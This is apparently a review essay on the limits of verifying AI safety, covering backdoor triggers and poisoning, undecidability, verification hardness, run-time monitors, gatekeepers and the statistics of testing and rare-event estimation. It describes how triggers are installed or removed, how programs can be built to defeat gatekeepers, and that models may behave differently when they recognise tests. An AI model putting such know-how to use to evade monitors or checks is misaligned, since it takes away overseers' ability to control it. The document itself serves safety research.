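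Suppose that n = 100 and the program is wrong about 37 + 45. If u is 68, the user asks for 37 + 68, which is 5 modulo 100, and for 45 − 68, which is 77. The sum of 5 and 77 is 82, so the user gets the correct answer without asking for 37 + 45. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). For large n, a user who repeats the procedure 101 times with new random numbers and takes the most common answer will be right about 99% of the time.

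Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for some kinds of machine learning model. One method applies when the true answer is close to a linear function of the input. To get a prediction for a suspicious input, the method picks two other inputs on a straight line with it. Each of the two, taken separately, is a random draw from the ordinary inputs, so the model probably handles it correctly. Two points determine a line, so the method can calculate a prediction for the suspicious input from the model's answers to the other two. It repeats this several times and takes the median. It needs no new labelled data, and it protects every input, including one that an attacker has chosen.

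The defender has to know that the model is accurate on most inputs, which a modest random sample can confirm. Yao's model would fail this check because it misbehaves on half of them. The defender also has to assume that the true answers have a simple form, which makes the method hard to apply to language models. An addition problem can be split into random pieces whose answers combine into the original answer, but there is no obvious way to split a request for a legal contract into random, unrelated requests whose answers combine into the contract. Even in the linear case, small errors can grow a lot. If each input consists of 100 numbers, the basic guarantee allows an error of 0.001 on ordinary inputs to become an error of 2 on the suspicious one. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models. But the results show that a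 trigger can be undetectable and still removable, so a valid version of Yao's theorem can't treat undetectable triggers as unremovable.

Cryptographic triggers are also hard to install. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the trigger by running the same training procedure. If no efficient procedure can learn the trigger, the attacker can't install it this way.

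Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two triggers of the same form that each depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the key was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was hard. The proof assumes the defender has examples of the trigger, which may be difficult to obtain. The result also doesn't apply to an attacker who edits the weights directly. So models with cryptographic triggers can exist, but creating one takes more than mislabeling some training data.

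### The enumeration paradox

Yao presents all these theorems as confirmation of a simpler argument, the enumeration paradox. Developers use machine learning because they can't write down every rule of safe behaviour. But Yao argues that to make the model safe, they need training examples that only a complete list of the rules could generate. If so, learning can't replace the list, because learning depends on it.

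People often produce correct examples without having a list of rules. Most people can recognise an insulting message, but few could write rules that separate every insulting message from every harmless one. A developer can collect people's judgements and train a model on them.

The paradox also wrongly assumes that learning a rule requires listing its cases. Suppose a system has to learn the highest safe dose of a drug, out of infinitely many possible doses. It receives 299 doses, drawn at random from those that doctors prescribe and correctly labeled "safe" or "unsafe", and takes the highest dose labeled "safe" as the limit. It will then be wrong only about doses between this limit and the true one. For more than 1% of prescribed doses to fall in that gap, all 299 examples must have missed the 1% of prescribed doses just below the true limit. The chance of that is 0.99^299, or slightly under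 5%, so 299 examples are enough to give an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence.

Learning theory has a general version of this result, which Kaneko applies to triggers. To get an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, a learner needs on the order of (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available rules can label in every possible way. For dose limits, d is 1, because no limit makes a higher dose safe and a lower one unsafe. The formula doesn't include the size of the input space.

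Yao could reply that this coverage is only probabilistic, and that safety means following every rule in every case. The formula also assumes that the examples come from the same mix of inputs the model will receive in deployment, and that d is not too large. If the available rules include every yes/no policy on 1,024 inputs, d is 1,024, and examples give the learner no information about inputs it hasn't seen. The paradox would then be roughly right. How strong the paradox is depends on Yao's conjecture that safety rules are mostly arbitrary and have little in common.

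Yao's own examples don't support such an extreme picture. Yao mentions statutes among the arbitrary rules, but a single speed limit applies to every journey on a road. Yao also points out that engineers must list all credible ways a bridge could fail before they build it. They list kinds of failure, such as the corrosion of a cable, and each kind covers countless particular events. Listing kinds is much more manageable than listing cases, but someone has to think of each kind. If nobody does, there may be no labelled examples of it to learn from.

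## Can a proof cover every input when tests cannot?

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs without anyone listing them, as the proof about sorting does. Verification means establishing, by proof or exhaustive analysis, that a property holds for all inputs in a stated domain. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no single program can do this for all computer programs. But language models are a special kind of program, and a developer doesn't have to verify whatever training produces. Developers can sometimes design the software surrounding a model so that the proof is easy.

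### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Running the program gives the answer if it finishes, but a program that is still running after a year might finish tomorrow. Alan Turing proved that the problem is undecidable, meaning that no single program can answer it correctly, in finite time, for every case. His proof used a program that gets a prediction about itself and then does the opposite, a device that Melo and colleagues later borrowed for checkers.

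Checking whether a program is safe is at least as hard as the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program ever stops. If you add an instruction that deletes a database to the end of any program that only performs a calculation, the new program is safe only if the calculation never ends. A perfect safety checker would therefore also solve the halting problem.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (10 is 3 + 7, for instance), so the program is safe to run if and only if the conjecture is true. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and there is no counterexample below 4 × 10^18. A programmer could understand every line of the program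 and still not know whether the safe will ever open, so the difficulty does not come from neural networks being hard to read.

Pérez-Acle ran this program for up to a million steps, enough to check every even number up to 2,000,004, and the safe stayed shut. The same test caught a program built on the false conjecture that every square number is below one million. That program opened the safe at step 1,001.

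The Goldbach program is either safe or unsafe, and a mathematician may one day prove which. Undecidability means every checker fails on some program, but another checker may well handle that program correctly.

Rice's theorem extends the result to almost every question about behaviour. It covers any property that depends on what a program does, not on how its code is written, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Suppose a program that runs forever and does nothing visible lacks the property, and some program Q has it. For any calculation, we can write a program that silently performs the calculation and then behaves like Q. This program has the property exactly when the calculation ends, so a checker for the property would solve the halting problem. If the program that runs forever has the property, the same argument works with a Q that lacks it.

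*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to alignment. If some systems are aligned and others aren't, and alignment depends only on what a system outputs, then no program can correctly decide whether each system is aligned in a class that includes all possible computations. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains an instruction to delete files, and these are often easy to answer.

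### The cost of checking a finite model

A deployed language model can't carry out every possible computation. Agarwal notes that it has a fixed context window, which limits how much text it can process at once, and calculates with numbers of finite precision. It therefore has finitely many possible inputs, and it always finishes because it passes each one through a fixed number of layers. Melo and colleagues point out that a checker could in principle try all 2^L inputs of L bits. For prompts of 1,000 tokens, that would take 10^5000 runs, more than anyone could carry out.

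Whether software that runs in a loop will ever do something forbidden is also decidable if its memory is finite. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states. If it runs without outside input and has done nothing forbidden after 2^m steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same cycle forever. But even with 300 bits of memory, less than 38 bytes, this check could take about 2 × 10^90 steps, which is too many to run. Pérez-Acle also proves that a checker that is always right about such machines needs at least roughly as much memory as they have.

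The question for finite models is therefore how much computation the checking takes. Yao has a theorem about this, with a standard, valid proof. The proof uses formulas that combine true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". A formula is a tautology if it is true for all values of its variables. Any formula can be turned into a policy that takes a list of values for the variables and outputs 0 (safe) if they make the formula true, or 1 (harmful) if they make it false. The policy is safe on every input only if the formula is a tautology. For example, "(A and B) or not A" is false when A is true and B is false, so its policy does harm on one of its four inputs.

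Four inputs are easy to check, but a formula with 300 variables has 2^300. Recognising tautologies is coNP-complete, which means that one counterexample quickly shows that a formula is not a tautology, and that a fast method for recognising tautologies would give fast methods for every other problem whose counterexamples can be checked quickly. "Fast" means polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. This is equivalent to the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved.

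Neural networks are no easier to check. Agarwal and Großmann both cite a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that it is NP-complete to check simple properties of ReLU networks, such as whether the output stays above 0.5 for all inputs in some range. This is hard because ReLU units can express logical formulas. If x and y are each 0 or 1, a unit that computes x + y − 1 and replaces negative results with 0 acts as "and", while 1 − x acts as "not". These two can build any formula, so a fast checker for networks would also be a fast checker for tautologies.

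The structure of the network also makes proof difficult. Each unit is either on, when it passes on a positive value, or off, when it outputs 0. Once we fix which units are on, the network is a linear function and is easy to check. But a network with 300 units has up to 2^300 on/off patterns. For transformers, the kind of network behind language models, Großmann cites a 2026 result that verifying even simple properties of one idealised type is EXPSPACE-complete, which rules out a fast general method even if P = NP.

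Yao claims that verification stays coNP-complete when the policy may err on a small share ε of inputs. The theorem requires ε to be smaller than the lowest nonzero error rate a policy can have, which is one in 2^m when inputs have m bits and are weighted equally. A tolerance that small allows no errors at all, so the extension adds nothing to the zero-error result. Yao nevertheless says that a tolerance of one in a billion is well inside the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. The theorem doesn't support this, because one in a billion is above its threshold when inputs have 30 bits (less than two tokens) or more.

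All these hardness results concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every fast checker fails on some networks, but those may not be the networks that developers train. Yao answers that capable systems will seek out edge cases, but this confuses worst-case inputs with worst-case networks. If a model looks for opportunities to do harm, we have good reason to care about rare inputs, but it doesn't follow that the model's weights are unusually hard to analyse. That would happen only if training favoured networks that are hard to analyse, and Yao's theorem gives no reason to expect this.

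### Agarwal's trilemma

A checker is sound if it never approves a system that violates the required property, and complete if it never rejects a system that satisfies it. Agarwal calls a checker tractable if it runs in polynomial time, and argues that no checker of alignment over the full input space can be sound, complete and tractable. A checker can meet any two of these conditions. One that rejects every system is sound and tractable, one that approves every system is complete and tractable, and a solver that works through every on/off pattern is sound and complete but may take exponentially long.

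The trilemma for ReLU networks follows from the hardness result. If P ≠ NP, no checker can be sound, complete and tractable. Gumbau Mezquita argues that the trilemma also holds for finite systems when the rule is as complicated as finding the winner of a chess game on a very large board. That argument relies on the conjecture that P ≠ PSPACE, which would follow from P ≠ NP.

Agarwal's second reason for the trilemma is statistical. A tractable checker can try only finitely many inputs. In the example, a model has one parameter θ and takes an input x, both between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, so θ must be at most 0.05. A model with θ = 0.04 is aligned and a model with θ = 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A checker that tries no input in that range gets identical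 results from both. To be sound, it must refuse to certify either model, but then it isn't complete, because the first one is aligned.

Agarwal calculates how many aligned models the checker must refuse. Any n test inputs divide the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps, at least one of which is at least 1/(n + 1) wide. Suppose the limit for alignment falls in the middle of that gap. All models with θ inside the gap give the same outputs on all n tests, so a sound checker must refuse every one of them, including the aligned ones in the lower half, which is at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. With nine tests at 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 and the limit at 0.05, the checker must refuse every aligned model with θ above 0.

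This bound depends on someone placing the limit after the tests are fixed. But the limit is part of the definition of alignment, so whoever designs the checker knows it. A single test at x = 0.05 gives the right verdict on every model except the one with θ equal to 0.05. Even a designer who didn't know the limit could do better than nine evenly spaced tests by choosing each test based on the earlier results. If each test halves the range in which θ could lie, nine tests narrow that range to 1/512 of its original width.

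A checker that can read the model needs no tests. It can look up θ and compare it with 0.05, which makes it sound, complete and tractable. Agarwal's definition of a checker allows this, since it gives the checker the system itself. But the proof of the statistical theorem covers only checkers that query the model, so the theorem is about black-box tests. Agarwal also says the statistical barrier would remain if P = NP. This is wrong for checkers that read the weights, because if P = NP, a fast program could determine from the weights whether a ReLU network ever violates a linear rule.

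Agarwal tested a sound and tractable checker on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. The rule was that the network's output must be at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. The checker used interval bound propagation, which carries a range of possible values through each layer instead of a single value. It certified boxes covering up to 49% of the input region. For boxes covering 64% or more, the calculated range extended below 0.5, so the result was inconclusive. For the whole region, the calculated lower bound was 0.0002.

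The ranges become too wide because the method ignores how values depend on each other. If x is between 0.5 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but subtracting the range from itself gives anything from −0.5 to 0.5. Splitting the region into smaller boxes narrows the ranges but takes more computation.

An exact check would also have been easy for this network. Each hidden unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. The output is linear on each piece, so its minimum there lies at a corner. The experiment shows that one method is imprecise, not that the trilemma prevents checking a network of this size. The network also may not obey the rule everywhere in the region, since its accuracy on a grid of points was 95%. If it doesn't, the checker was right not to certify it.

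The number of pieces grows very quickly with more inputs and layers. Agarwal describes exact solvers such as Reluplex and Marabou as practical for moderate-sized components, such as embedded controllers and classifiers with a limited range of inputs. Agarwal leaves open how much a sound and tractable checker could establish about a current language model. More computing power wouldn't be enough, because a solver can only check a rule written as a mathematical condition on the network's inputs and outputs, and nobody can write "don't help anyone commit fraud" that way.

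### Rules that finite evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle considers a case with three exact rules. An AI assistant writes small programs, and a gatekeeper program decides from the code whether each one may run. The programs have no time limit. Every verdict must come with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

| Rule | Evidence that a program breaks it | Evidence that a program obeys it |
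|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | A run in which the safe opens | Nothing that works for every program, because the next step could open the safe |
| Publish the same report whichever of two values a secret has | Nothing that works for every program, because a report that looks shorter may only be slower | Nothing that works for every program, because reports that match so far may differ later |
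| Eventually answer every request | Nothing that works for every program, because a late answer may still come | Nothing that works for every program, because there are always more requests |

Many programs can be certified safe. For example, a program that contains no instruction to open the safe never opens it. But Pérez-Acle proves that no list of checkable certificates covers all the safe programs, and shows how to construct a safe program that a given list misses. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A gatekeeper that certifies only safe programs can never certify this one, because the program would then find the certificate and open the safe. So the search never succeeds and the program never opens the safe, which makes it safe but uncertified. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple gatekeepers, and each was only about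 940 characters longer than its gatekeeper.

Pérez-Acle proves that finite evidence can confirm compliance with a rule about visible behaviour only if a finite record of events establishes compliance and nothing the program does afterwards can change that. "Publishes a signed statement before acting" is a rule of this type, while rules that require "never" or "always eventually" are not. Pérez-Acle advises writing rules in the confirmable form where possible. This is useful for audit trails, but it can replace the rule we care about with an easier one, since a program can publish its signed statement and then delete the database.

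A time limit of T steps makes all three rules decidable, provided the third also has a fixed number of requests, because the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps and see what happens. Reading the code isn't always faster. For any gatekeeper, there is a short program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code and then does the opposite of the verdict, so a verdict on that program is wrong if it comes well before the time limit. A gatekeeper that is always correct must therefore spend about T steps on some programs, which is no better than running them in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do no damage.

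Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers, each against the program designed to defeat it, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that ran the program for the full time was right at every limit. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that ran the program for half the time and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction.

For the next experiment, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million programs at random, so none were designed to defeat a test. There were 200,000 at each of 11 lengths, from 4 to 24 instructions. Excluding programs whose true status remained unknown, about 1.6% were unsafe. An 8-step test caught every unsafe program at the shortest length but missed 30.2% of those at the longest. At the longest length, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed only two unsafe programs, and a 128-step test missed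 none.

Longer tests were less helpful for secrecy. At 64 steps, the test wrongly refused between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on program length, and extending it to 4,096 steps didn't reduce these shares. More than 5,400 compliant programs still failed at 4,096 steps. Each published the same endless sequence for both values of the secret, but at different speeds, so one report was always ahead of the other when the test stopped.

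Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is adversarial, not typical. This holds for the random programs in the experiment, but as Pérez-Acle acknowledges, other kinds of program would give other rates. Useful software often does important things late. For example, a payroll program that pays salaries on the last day of the month won't do anything interesting in its first 128 steps. The experiment also doesn't measure how often a capable model would write programs intended to get past a gatekeeper.

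A checker can still be useful without classifying every program correctly. It needs a checkable rule that accepts every program it must admit and rejects every program it must refuse. Whether the rule accepts other safe programs doesn't matter. The Linux kernel uses such a checker for small extension programs called eBPF programs. It accepts only those it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones.

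This approach also rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured how many on simple machines, by admitting only those in which the forbidden action appears nowhere. That rule admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. A better list would reject fewer safe programs, but no checkable list can admit every safe program while excluding every unsafe one.

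### Stopping a program just before a forbidden act

A developer who only wants the safe to stay shut doesn't need to know whether a program would have opened it. In computer security, a run-time monitor watches a program as it runs and steps in when it is about to break a rule. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitors with two methods applied before a program runs: static analysis, which accepts or rejects the program, and rewriting, which changes it.

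One of their examples is a rule that a program must never write to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts up. A rewriter can turn any program into a version that checks each step before taking it and stops if the step would write to the boot sector. Every rewritten program obeys the rule. A program that already obeyed it behaves as before but runs more slowly.

This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because the rewriter never determines whether the original program was safe. The same method works on the Goldbach program without anyone having to settle Goldbach's conjecture. The rewritten program can search indefinitely for a counterexample, and if it finds one, it stops just before opening the safe.

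So a single technique can cover a rule for every input and every program, including programs nobody has written yet. Yao's diagonal construction doesn't undermine this coverage, because the wrapper acts last. The same approach works for a language model that acts through tools, such as the agent whose software provides no way to transfer money. If the software instead allows payments of up to $100, the model could send $1,000 in ten payments, so the software would also have to keep a running total.

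The guarantee requires that the wrapper detects every relevant act, can intervene in time, and is protected from tampering by the program. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* distinguishes actions that a monitor can control from those it can only observe. A monitor around an AI agent can block an outgoing email, for example, but it can only observe that another agent has sent one. Stopping the program also has to be safe, which it usually is when the program is editing files but may not be when it is landing a plane.

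*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gave the first precise account of which rules a monitor can enforce. The rule must forbid something bad from ever happening, and every violation must occur at an identifiable moment. Hamlen and colleagues later showed that these conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Many rules that matter for AI systems don't meet these conditions.

A program can break a secrecy rule without doing anything forbidden. Hamlen and colleagues describe a directory that contains a secret file. A program obeys the rule if it behaves as it would if the file weren't there. Suppose a program prints "hello" if the file exists and "good morning" if it doesn't. Either greeting is harmless on its own. The leak is the difference between them, and a monitor sees only the one the program prints.

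Rewriting can enforce this rule by removing the secret file from every directory listing the program receives. Programs that would have ignored the file are unaffected, and the others can't reveal it because they never receive it. This works well when a program can do its job without the secret. But an assistant that answers someone's email has to read private messages, so the developer can't withhold them. The assistant must judge which replies should use the information and which should leave it out.

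Monitors fail to enforce a duty to respond for a different reason. A program that must eventually answer could always still do so later, so the monitor never has a definite violation to intercept. Hamlen and colleagues give a similar example, a rule that a program must eventually halt, which no monitor can enforce. A developer could set a deadline of ten seconds and send a standard apology if the program hasn't answered by then. Everyone would get a reply, but a program that obeyed the original rule by producing a good answer in 11 seconds would now produce an apology.

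The hardest cases are harms that nobody can define precisely. A monitor must compute, from what has happened so far, whether the next act is forbidden. It can detect an attempt to send an email, but whether the message is an honest investment offer or a fraud may depend on facts about the company. Blocking all email would prevent the fraud but would also remove most of the assistant's usefulness. A developer could use another model to judge each message, but the guarantee would then be only as reliable as that model's judgement.

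### Building systems from proven parts

Melo and colleagues propose combining proven components only in ways that preserve what was proved. This works well for some basic properties. Each layer of a neural network performs a fixed number of operations, so a network made of a fixed number of such layers always finishes. Developers can also guarantee the range of a network's output. A network meant to estimate the probability that a picture shows a cat might produce a raw output of 1.3, which isn't a valid probability. A final step that replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below 0 with 0 guarantees a number in the right range for every picture, but not that the number is a good estimate.

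Loops can break these guarantees. A language model always finishes computing its next token, but it might never produce the token that ends its answer, so developers limit the length of its output. An agent that runs the model repeatedly might still never stop. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. This guarantees that the agent stops and makes its other properties decidable in principle, though deciding them might take an enormous amount of computation. The counter doesn't guarantee that the agent behaves acceptably before it stops.

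Most properties people want from an assistant are not so easily preserved when components are combined. One component might safely read a user's private files and summarise them for that user, and another might safely post text on a public website. Together they can publish the user's medical records. To prevent this, a developer would have to prove something about how information flows between components, as well as about what each one does.

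Another option is proof-carrying code, which Pérez-Acle lists among the gatekeeping methods in use. Whoever supplies a program must also supply a proof that it obeys the rule, and the gatekeeper only has to check the proof. Finding a proof may be very hard, but checking one is mechanical. The supplier could be an AI model that nobody trusts or understands, because the gatekeeper relies only on the proof. The gatekeeper will refuse some safe programs because they arrive without a proof.

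The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal, which David Dalrymple and colleagues published in 2024, would extend this approach to an AI system's effects on the world. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. This seems feasible, though laborious, for a chemical plant's controller, because engineers understand the physics, they can measure temperatures and pressures, and "the tank must not exceed 200 degrees" is a clear specification.

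The first two parts are much harder to envision for a general-purpose assistant. A world model would have to predict what millions of people will do with the advice they receive, and the specification would have to state which of the results are acceptable. Agarwal similarly argues that verifying a network is worthwhile only if that network is the one in use and the specification captures what people want. If the world model leaves out a way of causing harm, that harm can still happen despite a flawless proof. The approach looks more promising if a general-purpose model writes narrow programs, such as controllers, and a simple checker verifies the proof that comes with each one. The guarantee would then cover the programs, but not the model's advice, conversations or other behavior.

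## How much can a finite number of tests establish?

Developers learn most of what they know about a general-purpose model by testing it, because nobody can write the specification that a proof would need. In the late 1960s, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show that a program has bugs, but never that it has none. This is true when the tester knows nothing else about the program. With the right background knowledge, a few tests can prove a program correct, and even without it, random tests can establish an upper limit on how often the program fails.

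### When a set of tests is enough

Suppose we know that a program computes ax + b for some fixed a and b, and we want it to compute 2x + 3. If it returns 3 for x = 0 and 5 for x = 1, then b is 3 and a is 2, so the program is right for every x. Two tests cover infinitely many inputs only because we already knew that the program computes ax + b. If the program might contain an exception for x = 17, we would learn nothing about that input from the same two tests.

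In 1975 John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart worked out general conditions under which a finite set of tests can prove a program correct. They considered rules for choosing tests, such as "try two different values of x". A rule is reliable if the program either passes all the test sets the rule allows or fails all of them. It is valid if a faulty program would fail at least one of those sets. When a rule meets both conditions, passing any one set is enough, because a faulty program would fail them all. But to show that a rule meets both conditions, a tester has to know which faults are possible, and that is much of what the tests were supposed to reveal.

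William Howden proved in 1976 that no procedure can find, for every program, a finite set of tests sure to expose any fault. For example, suppose a program reports whether an even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and counts as correct only if it always reports "yes". If a procedure could supply such a set for this program, running the tests would settle Goldbach's conjecture. An adequate set does exist, since one counterexample is enough if the conjecture is false and any set will do if it is true, but nobody knows which set to use.

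Testers of ordinary software often try to cover the paths through a program, meaning the sequences of branches it can take. A program that makes 30 yes/no decisions in a row can have 2^30 paths, or about a billion. Each further decision doubles the number, so a thousand times as many computers would allow for only about ten more decisions. Symons and Horner made this argument about conventional software, and Spelda and Stritecky (2025) apply it to language models in *Security practices in AI development*. A developer has tested only a small sample of a model's responses and must predict the rest. Spelda and Stritecky argue that this prediction requires an assumption about how errors are distributed, and that the tests cannot confirm that assumption.

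The analogy with paths is loose because a language model performs much the same sequence of calculations on every input. A handful of prompts might cover every path through its code and reveal very little. The on/off patterns of its units are a closer counterpart, and the number of possible patterns also grows exponentially. The point about assumptions holds when testers choose prompts by hand. But if they draw prompts at random, they can put an upper bound on the overall failure rate without knowing where the failures lie.

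### Combinations of a few factors

Combinatorial testing needs far fewer tests than there are combinations of settings, because it assumes that each fault depends on only a few settings at once. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) illustrates it with a device that has 34 on/off switches, which have 2^34 (about 17 billion) combined settings. Any six switches have only 64 joint settings, and each test covers one of those 64 for every group of six. Across all groups of six, there are about 86 million joint settings to cover. If we set the switches at random 1,161 times, we would miss fewer than one of these on average, so some set of 1,161 tests must cover them all. Those tests would expose any fault that occurs whenever some group of six or fewer switches has particular settings.

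The number six comes from records of faults in software such as medical devices and web browsers. NIST researchers found no fault in them that required more than about six interacting factors. The method therefore depends on a complete list of factors and a limit to how many of them interact. Nobody seems to have established either for a language model.

The obvious factors are the positions in the prompt, each of which can hold any of 100,000 tokens. Any two positions can hold 10 billion combinations of tokens, and each test covers only one of them, so covering every pair of positions takes at least 10 billion tests. Covering every group of six positions takes at least 10^30. A developer could instead use broader features, such as the language, topic and tone of a request. That would make the number of tests manageable, but it assumes that the model behaves the same way on all requests with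 the same features.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) report evidence against this assumption in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. The new wordings often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. One request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. For Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand when the request used the word "belittle". A tester could add word choice to the list of factors, but would have to know which words matter.

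There is also no obvious reason why the behavior of a network that combines thousands of tokens should depend on at most six interacting factors. Cryptographic triggers like those discussed earlier can depend on as many input bits as the attacker chooses.

### The arithmetic of clean tests

Suppose a model fails on a share p of the inputs it receives. The chance that it passes n independent random tests is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so if the model passes all n tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. For example, a model with a true failure rate of 0.3% would pass 1,000 tests only about 5% of the time. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

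*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, which helps show what such rates mean in use.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with 2.5 billion messages |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 25 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.5 million |
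| 3 million | 1 in a million | 2,500 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 2 or 3 |

Aircraft engineers face this problem with the most critical flight systems, which typically must have at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same arithmetic, showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 340 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in 1993 that no feasible amount of testing could establish such reliability for flight software. They also considered having several teams write the same program and using the majority result. The failure rates multiply only if the versions fail independently, and testing for independence at such low rates is just as infeasible.

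Language models can be tested faster than aircraft, because answering a prompt takes less time than a flight. Three billion prompts is little more than a day of ChatGPT's traffic. But people or software must then judge all three billion answers. If an automatic judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, people will have about three million false alarms to check. If it misses half of the real failures, finding no failures in n tests supports an upper bound on the failure rate of only 6/n, instead of 3/n.

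The bound also requires the tests to be independent. Suppose a developer writes 30 prompts and makes 100 small variations of each. If all the variations of a prompt pass or fail together, the developer has run only 30 independent tests, and the bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

The bound also requires the tests to come from the same mix of inputs that the model will meet in deployment. If the mixes differ, but no input is more than ten times as likely in deployment as in testing, the failure rate in deployment is at most ten times the bound. But someone who finds a prompt that makes the model fail and posts it online can make that prompt millions of times as likely. And the bound doesn't apply if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

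Spelda and Stritecky describe how developers look for failures by red teaming, train the model on what they find, and repeat. Each round of training produces a different model, so clean results from before that round no longer count towards n. Passes on the prompts used in training don't count either. Even a little training can break a model's alignment. Spelda and Stritecky cite work by Qi and colleagues in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough.

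A model that is repaired and retested enough times will also eventually pass by luck. Under the 95% standard, a model that is barely too unreliable has a 5% chance of passing each time. After 20 rounds of repair and retesting that didn't improve the model, the chance of at least one pass would be about 64%.

### Estimating failures that are too rare to sample

Some methods can estimate a failure rate well below 1/n from n runs of the model. They rely on more than counting failures, and most of them are not black-box tests because they look inside the model.

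Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this on small transformers with one, two and four layers. They used random strings of a given type, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish tokens, and tried to predict how often the model would rank one particular token first. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs of each type to measure the true frequency. They then picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

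One family of methods, importance sampling, searches for inputs that favour the chosen token, draws them more often and gives each less weight to compensate. If the method makes an input 1,000 times as likely as usual, a hit on that input counts as a thousandth of a hit. The other family extrapolates from the model's internal activations. One such method splits the activations from each run into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it treats the two parts as independent.

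Both families did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling has to find some inputs that produce the rare output, which is the same search that red teams already carry out. If a trigger is too well hidden for red teams to find, the method will probably estimate the output's probability as zero.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the same three models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They point out that Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. In the new comparison, the input searches often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest tokens, while the method that recombines activations tended to overestimate.

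Their own method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. An event with a probability of one in a billion can be broken into nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten given the step before. The method keeps the internal states closest to producing the token, varies them and selects again, then multiplies the shares kept at each stage to estimate the overall probability. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered from token to token. Which method scored better depended on how heavily the score penalised underestimates. For a catastrophic failure, a developer might sensibly prefer the method that errs on the high side. The staged method also depends on a statistical model of the internal states, and Parulekar and Liu traced some of its worst underestimates to that model's poor fit in the extremes.

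These experiments concern a single token from a tiny model. Angell and colleagues worked with larger models and used a judge model to identify harmful answers. They held each prompt fixed and studied how the model's answers varied. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A test that checks one answer per prompt can therefore miss most of the prompts that will eventually produce a harmful one.

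To avoid drawing so many answers, they altered the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model and corrected for the change. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the real model and 1 in 10 in the altered one. It should appear about 50 times in 500 samples from the altered model. Because the alteration made the answer 1,000 times more likely, each appearance counts as a thousandth, for a total of 0.05 in 500, or 1 in 10,000. Across several benchmarks, this method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The estimate of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 is far too low to confirm with 10,000 plain samples, so there is little reason to trust the exact figure. But in plain sampling, the rewordings with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers sooner.

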